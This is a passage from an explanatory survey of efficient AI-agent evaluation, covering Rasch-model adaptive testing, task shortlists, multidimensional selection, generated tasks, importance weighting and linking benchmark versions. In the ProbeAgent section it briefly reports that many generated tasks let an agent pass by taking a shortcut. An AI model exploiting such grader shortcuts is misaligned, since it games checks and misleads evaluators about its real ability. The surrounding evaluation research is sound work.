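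Under the Rasch model, a task's Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's predicted chance of success, so it is highest when p is 50%. An agent of ability 0 has a 45% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.2, so that task's information is 0.25. On a task of difficulty 2, the agent's chance is 12% and the information is only 0.10.

Suppose the prior for the agent's ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first task has difficulty 0. If the agent passes, its most probable ability rises to 0.40, and the next task should have a difficulty near that. If the agent fails the second task, the estimate drops to 0.07. Later results move the estimate less and less.

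Information adds up over tasks, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ignoring the prior, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 45 tasks that carry 0.25 each, or 106 tasks of difficulty 2. If tasks are chosen at random and their difficulties follow a normal distribution centered on the agent's ability with a standard deviation of 2, each task carries about 0.15 on average, and the test needs about 73 of them. Choosing tasks well from such a pool reduces the number needed by at most about 40%.

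Some papers report much larger savings, but these come mainly from the size of the pool. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a standard error of 0.3 with 1.3% of their 2,815 medical questions. That is about 37 questions, close to what the formula predicts. A 50-task agent benchmark would need nearly every task to reach the same precision.

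The method also can't compensate for a saturated pool. If an agent passes even the hardest tasks 95% of the time, no task provides more than 0.05 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take more than 230 tasks.

### Why the percentage passed means little

An adaptive test moves each agent toward tasks it passes about half the time. *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education* explains that candidates all end up near 50% correct and differ in the difficulty of the questions they reached. Suppose two agents each pass 20 of 40 tasks, but the first agent's tasks had difficulties around −1 and the second's around 2. Their abilities are then about −1 and 2, so on a task of difficulty 0.5, the first has an 18% chance of success and the second 82%.

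Estimating a pass rate for the whole pool requires predictions for the tasks the agent wasn't given. The evaluator adds the number of tasks passed to the sum of the predicted chances of passing the rest, then divides by the size of the pool. If an agent passed 20 of 40 tasks and has an average predicted chance of 70% on the other 460, the estimate is (20 + 322)/500, or about 68%. Most of this estimate comes from the statistical model, so its accuracy depends on how well the model's assumption that one ability explains all the results holds.

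### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

The first step needs results from earlier agents. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks may not have them. Ge and colleagues tried to make up for missing results for coding agents by predicting a task's difficulty from its contents.

They first fitted task difficulties to agents' results in the usual way, then trained a linear model to predict those difficulties from two descriptions of each task. One was an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The other was a set of 15 ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. When rating a task, the language model had access to the instruction, the code repository, the tests and the reference solution.

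The researchers checked the predictions on tasks they had held back. The table shows how often each method gave a success a higher probability than a failure, where guessing would score 50%:

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Embedding | Ratings | Both | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.8% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 65.6% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 91.8% |
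| GSO | 71.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 91.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 73.2% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 93.2% |

The first column uses only the agent's overall success rate, so it treats all tasks as equally hard. The last column uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones, and is an upper limit. Task features closed 54% of the gap between the two on SWE-bench Verified but only about 30% on Terminal-Bench.

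The material beyond the instruction helped most on SWE-bench Verified and GSO, a benchmark on making programs faster. On GSO, ratings based on the instruction alone scored 71.0%, compared with 77.4% for ratings based on all the material. Removing only the reference solution lowered the score to 72.8%, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a request to speed up a program how deep the necessary changes go. On Terminal-Bench, ratings based on the instruction alone did almost as well as those based on all the material.

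Task difficulty is harder to predict for an entirely new benchmark. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, the ratings scored 69.6% on SWE-bench Pro and 74.3% on GSO, where fitted difficulties scored 91%. A designer could use ratings this accurate to notice that a draft suite has too few hard tasks, but they are an unreliable basis for an adaptive test, which uses the difficulties to estimate ability from passes. If every task were 0.5 harder than predicted, the test would underestimate every agent's ability by 0.5.

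### What adaptive selection adds for a new agent

Ge and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on SWE-bench Verified, using task difficulties estimated from other agents' results. They held out 30 combinations of model and scaffold, where each model and each scaffold had also appeared in other agents, and set a prior for each combination by adding the model's ability to the scaffold's. They then compared three ways to estimate the ability that each agent's full benchmark results would give: Fisher selection starting from this prior, Fisher selection starting from a vague prior, and random selection starting from the same vague prior.

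Before any tasks were run, the informed prior was off by 0.79 on average. Random selection needed about ten tasks to become that accurate. An error of 0.79 is still large, since it can turn a true 50% chance into a predicted 31% or 69%. By about 40 tasks, all three methods were about equally accurate.

Ge and colleagues explain that the results eventually outweigh the prior. That accounts for why the two adaptive versions converged, but random selection also caught up, so Fisher selection can't have added much by then either. The formula suggests that the difference in standard error between ideal and random selection shrinks as more tasks are run. In the bell-curve pool described above, the standard error after 40 tasks would be about 0.32 with ideal selection and 0.41 with random selection.

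A full run of 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so ten tasks cost $7 to $10. Running only 40 tasks saves more than $300, and picking those 40 at random achieves most of that saving. The prior is also unavailable when it would be most useful, because a newly released model has no results from which to estimate its ability.

### Rankings from tasks of middling difficulty

A single shortlist of tasks might work for every agent if running fewer tasks matters more than choosing them for each agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested a simple rule of keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Running one agent on all six benchmarks with cost data would cost about $447 less in total, assuming the remaining tasks cost as much as the average task.

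The table compares rankings from the shortlist with rankings from the full benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. Random shortlists had the same number of tasks, and the study drew 100 of them for each test:

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Middling tasks | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
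| τ-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On Terminal-Bench, the rule was no better than random selection. Elsewhere, it helps partly by avoiding the risk of an unlucky random draw, since an evaluator draws only once. Most of the benefit comes from dropping the hardest tasks, which nearly every agent fails. A shortlist of the easiest tasks ranked agents almost as well as the rule did, with an average correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.91, while a shortlist of the hardest tasks reached only 0.64.

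These correlations are too high for every shortlist, because the shortlisted tasks also count toward the full score. They are also calculated across whole leaderboards, and a task that half of past agents solved may be far too easy for the newest one. If the task's difficulty is 0 and the new agent's ability is 3, the chance of success is 95% and the task provides less than a fifth of the maximum information. An adaptive test would switch to harder tasks, but a fixed shortlist can't. The study therefore recommends full runs after a big jump in ability.

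Predicting the full score was harder than predicting the ranking. When the study held out one agent at a time, the best methods explained 90% of the variance in scores on average. When it held out every agent with a given scaffold, this fell to 65%, although the rank correlation stayed at 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, the score predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent. For instance, a new scaffold can raise all its agents' scores on tasks outside the shortlist, which would make the predicted scores inaccurate but leave the agents in the same order.

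Scaffolds are probably only part of the explanation, because the variance explained was lowest, at 54%, when the study held out a random fifth of the agents regardless of scaffold. But on the smaller benchmarks a fifth is only three to eight agents, and this measure is erratic in groups that small. Either way, a shortlist is suitable for reporting ranks, while a success rate should come from the full benchmark.

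The rule needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark to be usable, and from about fifteen to be stable. It also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four among its 65 tasks.

### One agent, tested hundreds of times

Companies often test successive versions of their own agent, so they have many past results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers employees' questions about data. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs from a 52-day period, the first half to calibrate the methods and the second half to test them.

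The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For the fixed subset, She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The subset therefore includes easy and hard questions, which are needed to estimate a pass rate. The middling-tasks rule is meant for ranking agents, which requires tasks that separate them.

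With 50 questions or fewer, the ordinary adaptive test was worse than random selection, which shouldn't happen if the Rasch model is right. The likely reason is that versions of the agent differed in which questions they passed, beyond any overall gain in ability. A test that assumes a single ability may then pick a few dozen similar questions and extrapolate from them to all the others. The adaptive test that allowed for several abilities was the most accurate at every budget. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports a related problem with software agents, where choosing tasks purely for the information they provide favors overly hard, similar tasks and makes the full score harder to recover.

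She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets. An adaptive test has to wait for each result before choosing the next question, while their system runs questions in parallel. If a question took five minutes, 200 in sequence would take almost 17 hours, far longer than the full benchmark takes now. Choosing questions in batches would reduce the delay, but the test couldn't use results from a batch to choose other questions in that batch.

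Fixed subsets also make versions easier to compare. When two versions answer the same 200 questions, much of the error from selecting those questions cancels out of the difference between their scores. This matters because an average error of 1 point is as large as many improvements a developer might hope to detect. She and Lin did not test how often any of the methods would miss a version that had become worse.

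The subsets also worked for other agents. On 299 runs of five other agent families, the 200-question subset had an average error of 1.47 points without recalibration, compared with 1.86 for random questions. Calibrating on the 14 runs from a single day worked about as well as calibrating on all four weeks of runs. She and Lin still recommend recalibrating after major changes to the agent, since task difficulties can drift.

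### Task types that an efficient test skips

A test that estimates one ability efficiently can miss the differences between task types that task-conditional scores are meant to measure. Suppose a pool contains coding tasks with difficulties near 0 and customer service tasks with difficulties near 2. Two agents both have an ability of 0 at coding, but at customer service one has an ability of −1 and the other 2. Fisher selection will give both agents only coding tasks until those run out. The test will then predict a 12% success rate at customer service for both agents, although the true rates are 5% and 50%. The standard error will still be small, because it is calculated as if each agent had only one ability.

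IRT models that also give each task a discrimination, a, can make this worse. The information is then a²p(1 − p), so tasks with low discrimination are chosen less often. This is usually an advantage, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the key. But in a pool made up mostly of coding tasks, the ability scale mostly measures coding, and a good customer service task may have low discrimination because other skills decide who passes. If a is 0.5 for that task and 1 for the coding tasks, then even at the ideal difficulty it provides only a quarter as much information as a coding task of the same difficulty.

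Skipping customer service tasks would do no harm if the general factor were strong enough for coding results to predict performance on them. Relying on that prediction is risky when the agents being compared perform similarly or when a single dangerous skill matters. *Knowing When to Stop* cautions that safety-critical tests may require comprehensive coverage, in which case no tasks can be skipped.

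### Content quotas

Educational testers have long handled this problem with content quotas, which fix each type's share of the test in advance. At each step, the algorithm finds the type furthest below its quota and picks the most informative task of that type. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024), for example, keeps the proportions of a 30-question physics test, with 27% of questions on Newton's first law and 10% on the second. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) instead requires the test to cover each of 12 chart types and 8 kinds of task. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, argue that shortened tests of language models need such rules too, or they may overemphasize narrow skills.

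Quotas reduce precision only slightly. In the example, 40 coding tasks give a standard error of 0.32. Replacing ten of them with customer service tasks that each provide 0.10 units of information raises it to 0.34, and adding seven tasks in the same proportions would bring it back to 0.32.

But a quota only guarantees that each task type appears. Ten tasks are too few for a useful customer service score. If the evaluator still fits a single ability, the estimate mixes coding and customer service in proportions that depend partly on the quota, so choosing the quota involves deciding how to weight the task types.

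An evaluator who wants a separate ability estimate for each task type can run an adaptive test for each. Measuring three types, each to a standard error of 0.3, would take about 135 tasks instead of 45, and more if a type has few tasks near the agent's level.

### Measuring several abilities at once

Multidimensional selection tries to estimate those separate abilities with fewer tasks. Each agent has several abilities, and each task has a number for how strongly it depends on each one. Fisher information becomes a matrix, which also records how uncertainty about one ability relates to uncertainty about another. She and Lin's algorithm picks the task with the largest product of p(1 − p) and the current variance of the mix of abilities the task depends on.

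Suppose the variance has fallen to 0.1 for coding but is still 1 for customer service. A coding task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. A customer service task with a 12% chance scores 0.10 × 1, or 0.10, so the algorithm switches to customer service without needing a quota. If the two abilities are correlated, each coding result also reduces the variance for customer service, so the method can use fewer tasks than separate tests would.

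*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* describes a rule that picks the task whose result would most reduce uncertainty in predictions for a chosen set of target tasks. A company could choose target tasks that resemble its own work, but it would first need results from enough agents on those tasks to know which abilities the tasks depend on.

The main drawback of modeling several abilities is the amount of data it requires. For She and Lin's benchmark, the one-ability Rasch model requires estimating 519 difficulties, while a five-ability model requires estimating 3,114 numbers. Meta had 287 calibration runs, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* had only 13 to 38 agents each. More data may not be enough. Even with 102 language models, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from multidimensional models than from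 a separate one-ability model for each benchmark.

The fitted abilities may not match the task types that a user cares about. If past agents that were good at coding were always good at customer service too, past results give no basis for separating the two, and the model will overlook the first agent that is good at only one. Quotas would still detect that agent, because they don't depend on past results. The two remedies can be combined. In *Multidimensional computerized adaptive testing in a certification or licensure context*, a medical licensing test balances content over the whole exam and uses multidimensional selection to make the scores for each part more reliable.

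## Generating new tasks and searching for failures

An adaptive test that draws on a fixed pool of tasks can only reveal failures on tasks in that pool. Some evaluators therefore use agents' results to write new tasks or alter old ones, either to keep a test difficult as agents improve or to look for weaknesses. Someone then has to check that each new task is solvable and fairly graded. The new tasks also rarely match the mix of tasks in real use, so the failure rate on them can be far from the rate a user would see.

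### From human adversaries to automated search

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind searched for rare, catastrophic failures in simulated driving and in the control of a simulated humanoid body. Random tests can miss such failures, so the team trained a predictor on the failures of weaker versions of the agent and used it to pick dangerous starting situations. In Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers described in 2021, people searched for failures by writing questions to fool a language model while it answered them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

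Language models now do much of the work of generating new tasks and searching for failures. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model some questions that the system being tested will probably get wrong and asks it to write a harder one. Without further guidance, the language model tends to write variations on one theme, such as counting apples, so *ProEval* also assigns it a topic each time. *PQR* (2026), a method for testing question-answering agents, also aims for variety, because repeatedly finding the same type of failure reveals little about an agent's other weaknesses.

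Tests for agents are harder to generate because they need a working environment and a grader. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents. Only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. Giving the assistants instructions, templates and current documentation raised this to 65%.

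*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated tasks are faulty. Its tool starts from 14 existing benchmark tasks and builds new ones, each with an environment, a grader and a reference solution. Of 1,451 attempts, 349 failed the usual automatic checks, which run the reference solution and an agent that does nothing. A language model then reviewed the rest and rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. The automatic checks caught only about a third of the rejected tasks, although the model may have rejected some sound ones.

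ProbeAgent also tests its explanations of failures. Suppose an agent adds up some figures but stops without saving the report. The tool writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the rest, such as a database query whose result the agent has to save. The tool tested 94 explanations on at least three siblings each. The failure recurred in none of the siblings for 48 explanations, and in two thirds or more for only 20. A plausible explanation of one failure is weak evidence of a general weakness. Some of the 48 may still describe real but intermittent errors, since an error that occurs in 30% of siblings will be absent from a set of three about a third of the time.

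### A benchmark rewritten four times

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, went further and rewrote a whole benchmark in response to agents' results. They started with 100 OSWorld tasks covering eight desktop programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Five agents attempted the original tasks and all four rewritten versions, with a limit of 50 steps per run. Only the results of Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash guided the rewriting, so the results of Qwen-3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 could show whether the tasks had become harder in general or just for the other three agents.

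Each round had four stages:

1. The system sorted the tasks by how the guiding agents had done, separating those they had mastered from those that divided them and those spoiled by technical faults.
2. A language model proposed new versions of each task. A version could involve more items, more exact values, a longer chain of dependent steps or a program feature that no task had used yet, but it had to keep the central demand of the original. The system rejected versions that would need more than 85% of the step limit.
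3. The language model wrote a grader that split the task into separate requirements and checked each one against the program's recorded state. An agent could earn partial credit.
4. One model produced a completed version of the task, and a second judged whether it met the instructions without seeing how the first had done it. The grader had to accept the completed version and reject both the starting state and deliberately flawed results.

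These are the averages for the five agents, where an "operation" is a specific action in a specific program:

| Round | Score | Tasks fully passed | Steps per run | Operations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 77.6 | 78% | 19.5 | 127 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 36% | 27.4 | 235 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 32% | 32.7 | 311 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23% | 37.4 | 391 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16% | 39.3 | 464 |

Scores fell most in round 1, when the graders changed along with the tasks. The original graders gave no partial credit, so the original and round 1 scores measure different things. In round 2 the average hardly changed, and three of the five agents scored higher than in round 1, although they needed more steps. Scores then fell by about six points in each of the last two rounds.

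The step limit may explain part of the later decline. In round 4, Qwen-3.7-Plus averaged 47 of the 50 allowed steps, so most of its runs must have ended at or near the limit. In those runs, the agent may have been slow rather than unable to do the work.

Over all four rounds, the guiding agents lost 31 to 35 points and the other two lost 24 to 27. The whole difference arose in round 1. After that, both groups lost about 13 points on average, which is good evidence that the tasks were becoming harder in general. The guiding agents' larger drop in round 1 might mean that the new tasks targeted their weaknesses, but they had also started 12 points higher and so had more points to lose. GPT-5.5, one of the other two, is an imperfect comparison because it wrote the tasks and the graders.

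Harder tasks did not separate the agents better; the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 21 points to less than 10. Wang and colleagues report a large rise in "boundary informativeness", but this measure is highest when the agents' average score on a task is 50%. A task on which all five agents score exactly 50% gets the maximum value, even though it gives no basis for ranking them.

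The benchmark became broader as the number of operations rose 3.65-fold, but the final version still covered only 27.5% of the feature categories on the researchers' list. Because the number of tasks was fixed at 100, each task had to include more operations. This makes it harder to tell which operation caused a failure, although the partial scores help.

To check the graders, people reviewed 400 of Kimi's runs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 84%. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, so the graders did not get worse as the tasks became more complex. But the review covered only one agent, and a 16% disagreement rate could matter when the agents are less than 10 points apart.

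Wang and colleagues also generated a separate series of tasks for each guiding agent. The system raised one demand after a clear pass, lowered it after a clear failure, and simplified or repeated the test after an ambiguous run. One such demand is the number of items to handle, which runs from a single target at level 0 to more than 12 at level 5. In the resulting profile, Gemini is strong at entering exact values but weak at treating many items consistently. This profile can help developers improve Gemini, but it is a poor basis for comparing agents because each faced different tasks.

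### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A search for failures should concentrate on the cases where an agent is likely to fail. An estimate of the failure rate has to reflect how common those cases are. Suppose a particular situation, such as a customer who changes an order midway, makes up 1% of an agent's use but 50% of its tests. The agent fails 40% of the time in that situation and 2% of the time elsewhere. The failure rate on the test is

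0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%,

while the rate in use is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.4%.

The test has found a real weakness, but 21% is almost nine times the actual failure rate.

Importance weighting corrects this by reweighting each result. The weight is the situation's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the special situation and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for everything else. In 200 tests, half of each kind, the expected number of failures is 40 in the special situation and 2 elsewhere. The weighted failure rate is (40 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.98)/200, or 2.4%.

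The correction removes the bias, but the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for 200 tests drawn at random from use. It is less precise because most failures in use happen outside the special situation, where only half of the tests were run. The most precise estimate of the overall failure rate would come from giving the special situation about 3% of the tests. If the agent failed only 0.01% of the time elsewhere, the best share would be about 33%. Oversampling dangerous cases therefore works well for estimating the overall rate when nearly all failures come from them. It is also useful for measuring the failure rate in the special situation, which would appear only about twice in 200 random tests.

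When the cases come from a fixed pool, evaluators can set and record the chance of choosing each one. Active testing uses a statistical model to choose the cases that will be most useful for the estimate, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of active testing with random sampling on nine sets of questions, running 1% of each set. Active testing had the smaller error in 13 of the 36 comparisons. Their own method, ProEval, beat random sampling on all nine sets when it used other models' results to predict the untested answers, and on six sets without those results.

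Tasks written by a language model are harder to weight, because the weight depends on how likely the model was to write a particular task and how often that task would come up in use, and nobody knows either. An evaluator can sort the tasks into types and weight the types, but the model may have picked unusually hard cases within each type. If that raised the failure rate outside the special situation from 2% to 10%, the weighted estimate would be 10.3%, more than four times the true rate. As with any reweighted suite, cases that never appear in the test also stay unmeasured.

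Counts of failures from separate searches are a poor way to rank agents, because each search follows its own path. ProbeAgent found 35 distinct groups of failures for GLM-5 and 6 for its successor, GLM-5.2, in the same scaffold, but Huang, Ma and colleagues caution that the counts are not matched comparisons. A developer can use the searches to decide what to repair, then run both agents on a random sample of real work to measure the improvement.

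### Questions that a model has already missed

Designers can bias a test in the same way without adaptive tasks, by keeping only the questions that existing models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from 2025, is a well-known example. Its designers tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this is why the first scores looked so different from those on other benchmarks.

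Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a milder filter to easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They then wrote variations and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. The final test has 136 families of four similar questions.

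Even a filter that keeps every question with at least one failure can change the failure rate a great deal. Suppose that models fail 1% of the time on nine tenths of the candidate questions and 30% of the time on the other tenth, for an overall failure rate of 3.9%. After 20 attempts at each question, about 18% of the first group and nearly all of the second will have produced at least one failure. The harder questions then make up 38% of the test instead of 10%, and the same models would fail 12% of the time on new attempts.

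This effect is smaller for newer models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the published results came out after the question-writing ended, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. This is good evidence that models with high accuracy can still be inconsistent on questions of this kind. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not a uniform sample of everyday use, so the remaining 14.2% is not an estimate of how often the models fail ordinary users.

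Choosing questions that old models missed can also lower new models' scores, because models share weaknesses. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, while the other three caused few failures. If a developer's new models inherit weaknesses from its old ones, the choice of models for the filter could also affect the ranking. Of the seven models used for the filter, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, whose models took first, second and fourth place. The filter had fewer chances to find weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models, though those models may also be better at these questions.

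The designers also kept only families in which at least three of four people had solved the original question. This step and a later audit for faulty questions raised people's accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. Because the test selects for human successes and model failures, it would exaggerate people's advantage over the models used for filtering.

### Developers who train for the test

Developers adapt to evaluations too. A developer that knows what a benchmark tests can train its model for those kinds of task and neglect others. This differs from memorizing leaked answers, because the model does get better at the tested work. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this as a game between an evaluator who wants a model that is good at everything that matters to society and a developer who wants the highest published score.

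The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains its model, and then the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score. Each side knows about only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator has missed. The developer doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has, so it must rely on its beliefs about them.

Suppose coding, office work and customer service matter equally, but the evaluator has no customer service tasks. If the evaluator publishes its task list, the developer has no reason to train for customer service. If it keeps the list private and draws from it at random, a developer that thinks all three are equally likely to appear will train for all three, so the agent will get better at customer service even though the evaluator can't test it.

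Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks with gaps can guarantee the best result for society. This is a worst-case result, so the loss could be small if training for coding also improved customer service, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world.

They also prove a limit on society's loss when the evaluator draws one private task at random. The loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and the distance is the share of probability that the beliefs assign to the wrong tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the developer misplaces 10% of the probability, society could still lose up to 0.4. Above 25%, the limit exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than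 for its size.

Secrecy works here only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer that correctly guesses there are no customer service tasks will ignore customer service anyway, and each round of testing makes that guess easier. In the model, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that exist. With 400 possible tasks, this fraction reaches 0.33 after ten rounds that reveal 20 tasks each, and 0.11 after ten rounds that reveal 5 each. But a score based on 5 tasks has a standard error of about 22 points at a 50% success rate, twice that of a score based on 20.

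The way out of this dilemma is to keep finding neglected kinds of work and adding them. Truong and colleagues used data from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, to simulate 200 rounds with an evaluator that at first could test only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its mix of tasks, but rose and then declined if it did. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely changing the mix, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. The simulated models had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so the results depend on the assumption that specializing in some skills leaves less budget for the others.

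Hiding questions is therefore not enough. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private, which makes memorization harder, but its categories are public, so a developer can still train specifically for one of them, such as counting objects in pictures. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kinds has the same weakness. The mix of tasks has to shift toward uses the test has neglected, which failure searches, coverage audits and users' complaints can help identify. Progress may be slow, because adding tasks takes work even when plenty exist. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a long-running language model benchmark, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

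When the mix of tasks is private and changing, users also can't reweight a score to match their own work unless they have results by task type, and outsiders can't audit the tasks. An evaluator could publish the tasks and their proportions when it retires a version of the test, but this would show developers what to train for unless the next version covers different kinds of work.

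## Comparing scores over time when the tests change

Suppose agent C passes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while agent D passes 80% and 30%, so C is better at both. If C takes a test with 20% easy tasks and D takes one with 80% easy tasks, C scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%, or 50%, and D scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%.

An adaptive test deliberately gives stronger agents harder tasks, and a benchmark that changes over time can do the same by accident. If the designers replaced many easy tasks with hard ones between the release of agent D last year and agent C this year, C could score 20 points lower than D overall, and nobody could tell from the totals that C is 10 points better on both easy and hard tasks.

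Scoring easy and hard tasks separately, or giving the two kinds equal weight, would reveal the mistake. Equal weighting puts C at 65% and D at 55%. But both methods assume that "easy" means the same thing in both versions. If designers call a task easy when most current agents pass it, a task labeled hard in one version can be labeled easy in a later one because agents have improved. Comparing scores over time requires keeping either some of the tasks or some of the agents the same.

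Published results often aren't tested under the same conditions from one model to the next. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) checked 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new flagship models. Only about a third of the agent results in a card used the same benchmark, version, subset and surrounding software as the card for the company's previous flagship.

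### Linking through shared tasks

An anchor task is a task that designers keep unchanged between versions of a test. They need anchors because each version's difficulty scale has its own zero. If they set the zero at the average difficulty of the tasks, and the new version is easier overall, an unchanged task will get a higher difficulty value on the new scale.

With the Rasch model, linking takes four steps:

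1. Keep five tasks from the old version in the new one.
2. Fit the model to each version's results separately.
3. Compare the anchors' average difficulty on the two scales. Here it is 0.5 on the old scale and 0.9 on the new. The tasks are the same, so the gap of 0.4 must come from the scales.
4. Subtract 0.4 from every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A new agent's ability of 1.6 becomes 1.2.

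Without the last step, the model would predict that this agent passes an old task of difficulty 1 about 65% of the time, when the right figure is 55%.

Now suppose the solution to one anchor has leaked and new agents have trained on it, so the anchor looks 2 units too easy. This lowers the average of the five anchors by 2/5, or 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. The correction becomes zero, and the new agent's score stays at 1.6. Every other agent tested on the new version also gets a score 0.4 too high, even if it never saw the leaked solution.

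The median shift across the anchors is safer to use than the mean. If four anchors shift by +0.4 and a fifth, which has leaked, shifts by −1.6, the mean shift is 0 but the median is 0.4. The median fails if most of the anchors have leaked.

Even sound anchors leave some random error. If the shift in each anchor is uncertain by 0.3, the average shift is uncertain by 0.13 with five anchors and by 0.07 with 20. This error is the same for every agent on the new version, so testing more agents doesn't reduce it. It also builds up over successive versions, reaching 0.27 after four links with five anchors each.

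In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) explain that when an IRT model gives tasks a discrimination, both the unit and the zero of its scale are arbitrary. Linking two such scales may therefore require stretching one as well as shifting it. The Duolingo English Test, a language exam whose questions change constantly, uses both adjustments. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) calibrated four quarters of results separately and then linked them. They gave more weight to anchors with more responses, dropped the 10% of anchors that fitted the link worst, and repeated this up to five times. They also recalculated the link for 200 plausible sets of question parameters so that the final margins of error would include uncertainty in the link.

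The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. But each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers. An agent benchmark with a few dozen agents gives much less precise estimates of its anchors' difficulties, and makes a bad anchor harder to spot.

Anchors also have to suit the agents' level. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrates a reusable set of anchors on a panel of language models, but the set may have too few tasks near the level of a model outside the panel's range. The paper proposes generating tasks near that model's level and attaching them to the existing scale.

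### Linking through shared agents

Evaluators can also link two tests by giving both to the same agents. This is difficult with people, who remember questions and keep learning, but a language model with fixed weights can take any number of tests without improving. Li and colleagues relied on this to calibrate a large benchmark in parts, since every model had answered every question.

If three shared agents have an average ability of 1.0 on the old scale and 1.4 on the new, the evaluator subtracts 0.4 from all scores on the new scale. A task leak doesn't affect this link if the shared agents finished training before the leak. New agents that trained on the leaked tasks will still get inflated scores, but they won't distort other agents' scores through the link.

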